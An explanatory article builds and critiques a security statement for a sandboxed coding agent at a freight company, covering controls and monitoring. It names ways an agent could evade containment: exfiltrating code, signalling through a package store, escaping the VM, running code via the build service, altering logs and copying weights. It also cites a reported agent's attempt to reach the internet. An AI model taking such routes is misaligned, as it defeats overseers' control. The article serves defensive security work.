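> This statement covers Fennick Coder 4.2.0 at Halden Freight, as configured on 27 November 2026. The system consists of the scaffold, sandbox, network gateway, package store, access tokens and log. The model, Halden's own servers and Halden's reviewers are outside it. As long as the six assumptions below hold, the agent cannot change anything outside its sandbox except branches whose names begin with "agent/". It cannot send Halden's code or data anywhere except to those branches and the model provider. The claim holds against an outsider who plants instructions in files or libraries that the agent reads, and against the model itself if it exceeds its limits in pursuing its task. It covers attacks rated at up to 13 points on the Common Criteria scale, scored assuming the attacker has the best model publicly available on 27 November.

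US agencies also separate these two adversaries. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test capable agents. (NIST is the US standards institute and CISA the civilian cyber defence agency. Since an executive order of 29 September, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. They count an action as instructed if the agent is obeying text that an outsider planted.

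The sandbox has to stop both kinds of action, but Fennick needs to test them differently. Testers can imitate the outsider by planting instructions in files. They also need tasks that show what the model does by itself when it has a reason to exceed its limits, including some tasks with no legitimate solution.

### Six assumptions

| Assumption | Owner | Live check | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
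| The sandbox computers connect to other systems only through Fennick's gateway | Halden's head of networks | Every ten minutes, a probe in an empty sandbox tries to reach a test server that is known to be answering | The agent can reach whatever the extra connection reaches. Halden stops all tasks |
| The repository server lets each task's token read one repository and write only to "agent/" branches | Halden's repository administrator | Before each task, the scaffold tries to read a second repository and to change the main branch. The server must refuse both | The agent can read or change other code. Halden revokes all tokens |
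| The repositories contain no working password or key | The lead engineer for each repository | A scan before each task | The agent can use the key on any system it reaches, and the model provider may receive a copy. Halden replaces the key |
| The model provider has switched off its own web search and code-running tools for Fennick's account | Fennick's head of operations | Every hour, Fennick requests a web search, which the provider must refuse | The model can send code to websites from the provider's servers. Fennick closes the gateway |
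| Halden's build service works as intended | Halden's build team | The service's status page shows no fault | Proposed changes wait longer for their tests |
| A trained engineer reads the log before restarting any task that an alert has paused | Halden's head of security | Once a week, at a random hour, Fennick triggers an alert on a test task that nobody should restart | A task that broke a limit continues. Halden then requires two people to approve each restart |

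The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to settle most of the second column before they deploy an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, they should decide who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. Halden's head of security has to be able to stop every task without asking the engineers whose work would be delayed.

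The assumption about the provider's tools is easy to overlook because they run on the provider's computers. Some model providers offer web search as part of the service. If Fennick left it on, the model could contact websites, and the only traffic through Halden's gateway would be an ordinary request to the model.

The weekly alert tests people as well as software. The cloud company AWS similarly advises customers who run agents on its service to test their containment procedures every quarter. It also advises them to require several people to authorise an agent's return from quarantine.

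### Five covered threats

| Threat | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions lead the agent to send code to an outsider | The gateway blocks every destination except the model service, the package store and the repository server | Testers spent ten days inside the sandbox and never reached a test server that was answering throughout |
| The agent uses the package store to reach the internet or to leave messages for other tasks | The store copies approved libraries once a night. Sandboxes can only read from it, and it never contacts the internet at their request | Testers sent 5,000 unusual requests. The store forwarded none of them and kept nothing that another sandbox could read |
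| The model gets stuck on a task and breaks out of its virtual machine | Fennick installs security updates before each task and destroys the machine afterwards | No escape in 1,200 test tasks, 300 of which had no legitimate solution |
| The agent changes code without review | The token can write only to "agent/" branches and cannot approve a change | Testers tried all 46 operations that the repository server offers, and it allowed only the intended ones |
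| The agent alters the log to hide what it did | Fennick keeps the log outside the sandbox | Fennick has never found an altered log |

Most of these controls follow current government advice. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for any network access the agent needs. They also want developers to limit communication between agents to the intended channels. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so Fennick repeats its checks during operation.

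The NCSC published interim advice in August, after the summer's incidents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice recommends blocking connections by default and giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. The advice also recommends separating the place where the agent's commands run from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. Fennick's design separates these, so an agent that takes over its virtual machine still does not control the gateway or the model service.

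The industry's advice is similar but puts more weight on convenience. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls, such as a blocked connection, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text. The Forum thinks deterministic controls alone may make an agent less useful than customers want, so developers may add probabilistic ones. Fennick can also run a classifier, but the statement does not rely on it, because a persistent adversary may find wording that it misses.

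The Forum also describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who plants instructions can steal data much more easily from an agent that has all three. Fennick Coder needs the private code and reads libraries that strangers wrote, so Fennick can restrict only the third property. This makes the gateway the most important control in the table.

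### Exclusions, residual risk and signature

| Excluded threat | Reason | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the virtual machine worth 14 points or more | Fennick has not tested against stronger attackers. It publishes its scores and recalculates them every three months | Halden |
| Theft of the model's weights | The weights are on the provider's servers, and the provider has accepted responsibility in its contract | The model provider |
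| A Halden employee deliberately misuses the agent | Halden hires and supervises its staff, and has agreed to this exclusion in writing | Halden |
| A reviewer approves a harmful change | Review is Halden's own process | Halden |

The statement closes:

> Residual risk: we saw no escape in 1,200 test tasks, which supports an upper limit of 0.25% per task; live checks found a working password in a repository twice in 90 days; we have not estimated how likely the excluded threats are.
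>
> This statement is void from 26 February 2027. It is void earlier if the model, a tool or a permission changes, if anyone reports an escape, or while any live check fails. Tasks stop whenever it is void.
>
> Signed: Ruth Adeyemi, head of product security, Fennick, 27 November 2026

At the limit of 0.25%, 200 tasks a week would lead to one escape every two weeks on average. The tests cannot rule out that rate, so Halden has to decide whether it can accept it.

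### What a hostile evaluator finds

A hostile evaluator would first challenge the assumption that Halden's build service works as intended. Like many companies, Halden has the service compile new code and run its tests as soon as anyone proposes a change, so that reviewers can see the results. The service has internet access and holds the keys that Halden uses to update its live systems. The agent's code therefore runs outside the sandbox, where those keys are held, before any reviewer has looked at it.

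The build service is working exactly as intended when this happens, and its status page shows no fault. All six assumptions are true and the claim is still false. Fennick wrote the assumption with late test results in mind, and the vague wording hid a threat. The build service accepts input from the agent and can reach things that the agent can't, so Fennick should have treated it as part of the barrier. The repaired assumption reads:

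> Halden's build service runs code from an "agent/" branch only after a reviewer has approved that exact version. Halden's head of build systems owns this assumption. Once a day, Fennick proposes a change containing a harmless program that reports back if it runs, and leaves the change unapproved. If the program reports back, the agent's code can run without approval and use the build service's keys and internet connection. Halden then stops all tasks and replaces the keys.

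Fennick also adds a sixth covered threat, that the agent's code runs outside the sandbox before review. As a control, the scaffold runs the tests for unapproved changes in the sandbox. For evidence, Fennick proposed 50 test changes, and none ran outside the sandbox before approval.

The words "that exact version" stop the agent from adding code to a branch after a reviewer has approved it. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, warns more generally that if a system checks a permission once and never again, an attacker can exploit the outdated approval.

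This repair makes the reviewer the last barrier between the agent's code and Halden's keys, so the evaluator next examines the exclusion of reviewers' mistakes. Fennick justifies this exclusion by saying that review is Halden's own process. But Fennick's agent writes the explanations that reviewers read, and Fennick could easily measure how often reviewers approve something harmful. It left the threat out because the result might be embarrassing. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that some users ignore approval requests or click through them, which may create an "illusion of oversight".

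After running the test, Fennick replaces the exclusion with this:

> The agent's code can run outside the sandbox once a reviewer approves it. In a trial, Halden's reviewers approved 9 of 60 changes in which we had planted a harmful fault. Any change to files on the attached list, which covers logins, payments and the build service, therefore needs two reviewers who work separately. Halden bears the risk to its own systems and will compensate its customers for any loss to theirs.

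Reviewers in the trial missed 15% of faults, although with only 60 changes the true rate could be as high as about a quarter. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, they would both miss a fault about 2% of the time. But they read the same explanation from the agent, so the real figure is probably higher, and Fennick should measure it too. The fixed list of files also matters. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

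The control without evidence is the one that protects the log. "Fennick has never found an altered log" is what Fennick would write if nobody had altered one, and also if an agent had done it well. SANS, a security training organisation, puts the same point to companies in a self-assessment, asking whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their records or could say only that they had found no sign of it. The location of the log is not enough either, since the scaffold has to write to it and an agent might take over the scaffold. Fennick rewrites the row:

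> This control keeps the log on a separate computer that accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it. The evidence comes from two tests. Testers with full control of the scaffold tried to change or delete 200 entries and failed. When we altered one entry directly on the log's disk, the hourly fingerprint check detected it.

The evaluator has one more objection, which rewording the statement cannot fix. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and working on a haulage company's private code hardly qualifies. Halden can follow the advice more closely by keeping the agent away from the repositories that handle payments and customers' addresses. If it still wants the agent to work on sensitive code, the person who accepts the risk should record that Halden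 is departing from the advice and explain why.

Fennick can now rewrite its product page:

> Fennick Coder sends parts of your code to our model provider. The code it writes runs on your systems only after your reviewers approve it, provided you set up your network and build service as we describe.

This version is duller than the original, but a buyer learns from it that the code does leave the network and that their own staff have work to do.

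### The same statement for an internal research model

An AI developer could use Fennick's statement as a starting point for a research model that it trains and tests on its own computers. The October guidance mainly addresses this case. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices are especially for models before deployment and models with reduced safeguards.

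Weight theft moves from the excluded threats to the covered ones, because the weights are now on the developer's own network. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. The statement needs a row for each of these channels, listing a control and the results of an attempt to defeat it.

During training, the statement can't name a fixed version such as "Version 4.2.0", because the model changes from hour to hour. It has to cover a range of training, for example until the model reaches a stated score on a test of hacking ability. The developer then tests the model at regular intervals and stops training when its score exceeds the stated one. The best public model is also no longer a suitable limit on the attacker's strength, since the research model may be stronger.

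Monitoring also needs better evidence. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain a model under test. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. A developer that does so should state what share of the alerts and transcripts people examined, and how often they disagreed with the AI monitor.

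The conditions that void the statement should include near-misses. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The failed attempt by one of OpenAI's agents to reach the internet through the package server on 8 May would probably have qualified. Under a statement with this condition, OpenAI would have had to stop and examine the server two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

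A head of product security is too junior to sign the statement. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being told the risks. There is also no customer to accept part of the risk, so the statement should identify the outside auditor who examined it and specify whom the developer will warn after an incident, and how quickly. The last three of the agencies' ten practices cover these warnings to affected parties, the government and the public.

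### Weekly releases

Fennick releases a new version every Friday, and its managers will object that nobody can produce such a document every week. They are right about the full document. If each one takes 30 working days to write and test, 52 would take 1,560 working days a year, which is full-time work for about seven people.

But little of the statement changes from one Friday to the next, and much of it would be the same for any company that sells a coding agent. So Fennick can split it into a shared profile, which works like a protection profile, and a short supplement for each release.

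| Part of the statement | In the shared profile | In the supplement for each release |
|---|---|---|
| System | The kind of agent and the components that every statement must cover | Exact versions and settings, and what has changed |
| Threats | The common list, with prescribed tests | Any threat at this deployment that the profile lacks |
| Controls | The minimum that every vendor must provide | Test results for this version |
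| Assumptions | Standard wording and live checks | The owners' names and the latest results |
| Exclusions | Those that any vendor may make, with the reasons | Any others, with reasons and whoever bears the risk |
| Residual risk and signature | The method of calculation | The figures, the expiry date and the name |

The supplement for the following Friday might read:

> Fennick Coder 4.2.1 at Halden Freight, 4 December 2026, under version 1.3 of the coding-agent profile. The scaffold now repeats a failed test up to five times. The model, tools and permissions are the same as in 4.2.0. This version passed all 212 automated tests, and all six live checks passed this morning. We looked for threats that the profile lacks and found none from this change. The residual risk and expiry date are the same as for 4.2.0. Signed: Ruth Adeyemi

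If a supplement takes half a day, a year of them takes 26 days. If Fennick also wrote a full statement every quarter, that would add 120 days, and the total of 146 would still be less than a tenth of 1,560.

Some changes need more than half a day. If Fennick adds a browser tool, the agent gains a new route to the outside, and somebody from another team should review the new threats before release. If Fennick switches to a new model, testers have to attack the sandbox again with that model, which might take two weeks. Halden can keep using the old model in the meantime. Fennick's salespeople will dislike the delay, but it applies only to the releases most likely to invalidate the old evidence.

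The profile's authors may overlook a threat, so each supplement must answer the question about additional threats, and the profile must allow vendors to add them. The choice of authors also matters. ISO/IEC's guide describes protection profiles as typically written jointly by large customers, government departments and developers, so that the requirements meet customers' needs and are technically feasible.

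NIST, a US government agency, is preparing "overlays" for AI systems that could supply many of the controls. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of security controls, with guidance, adapted from a general catalogue. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects. The January release plan, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), puts the volume on agents last of five, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. Fennick releases 52 versions a year, so it can't wait for that volume.

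An overlay would also cover only part of the profile. It lists controls, so the profile's writers would still have to identify the threats and write the assumptions. They could start with NIST's (2026) draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, published on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, for threats from outsiders. The incidents of 2026 are a better starting point for threats from the model itself.
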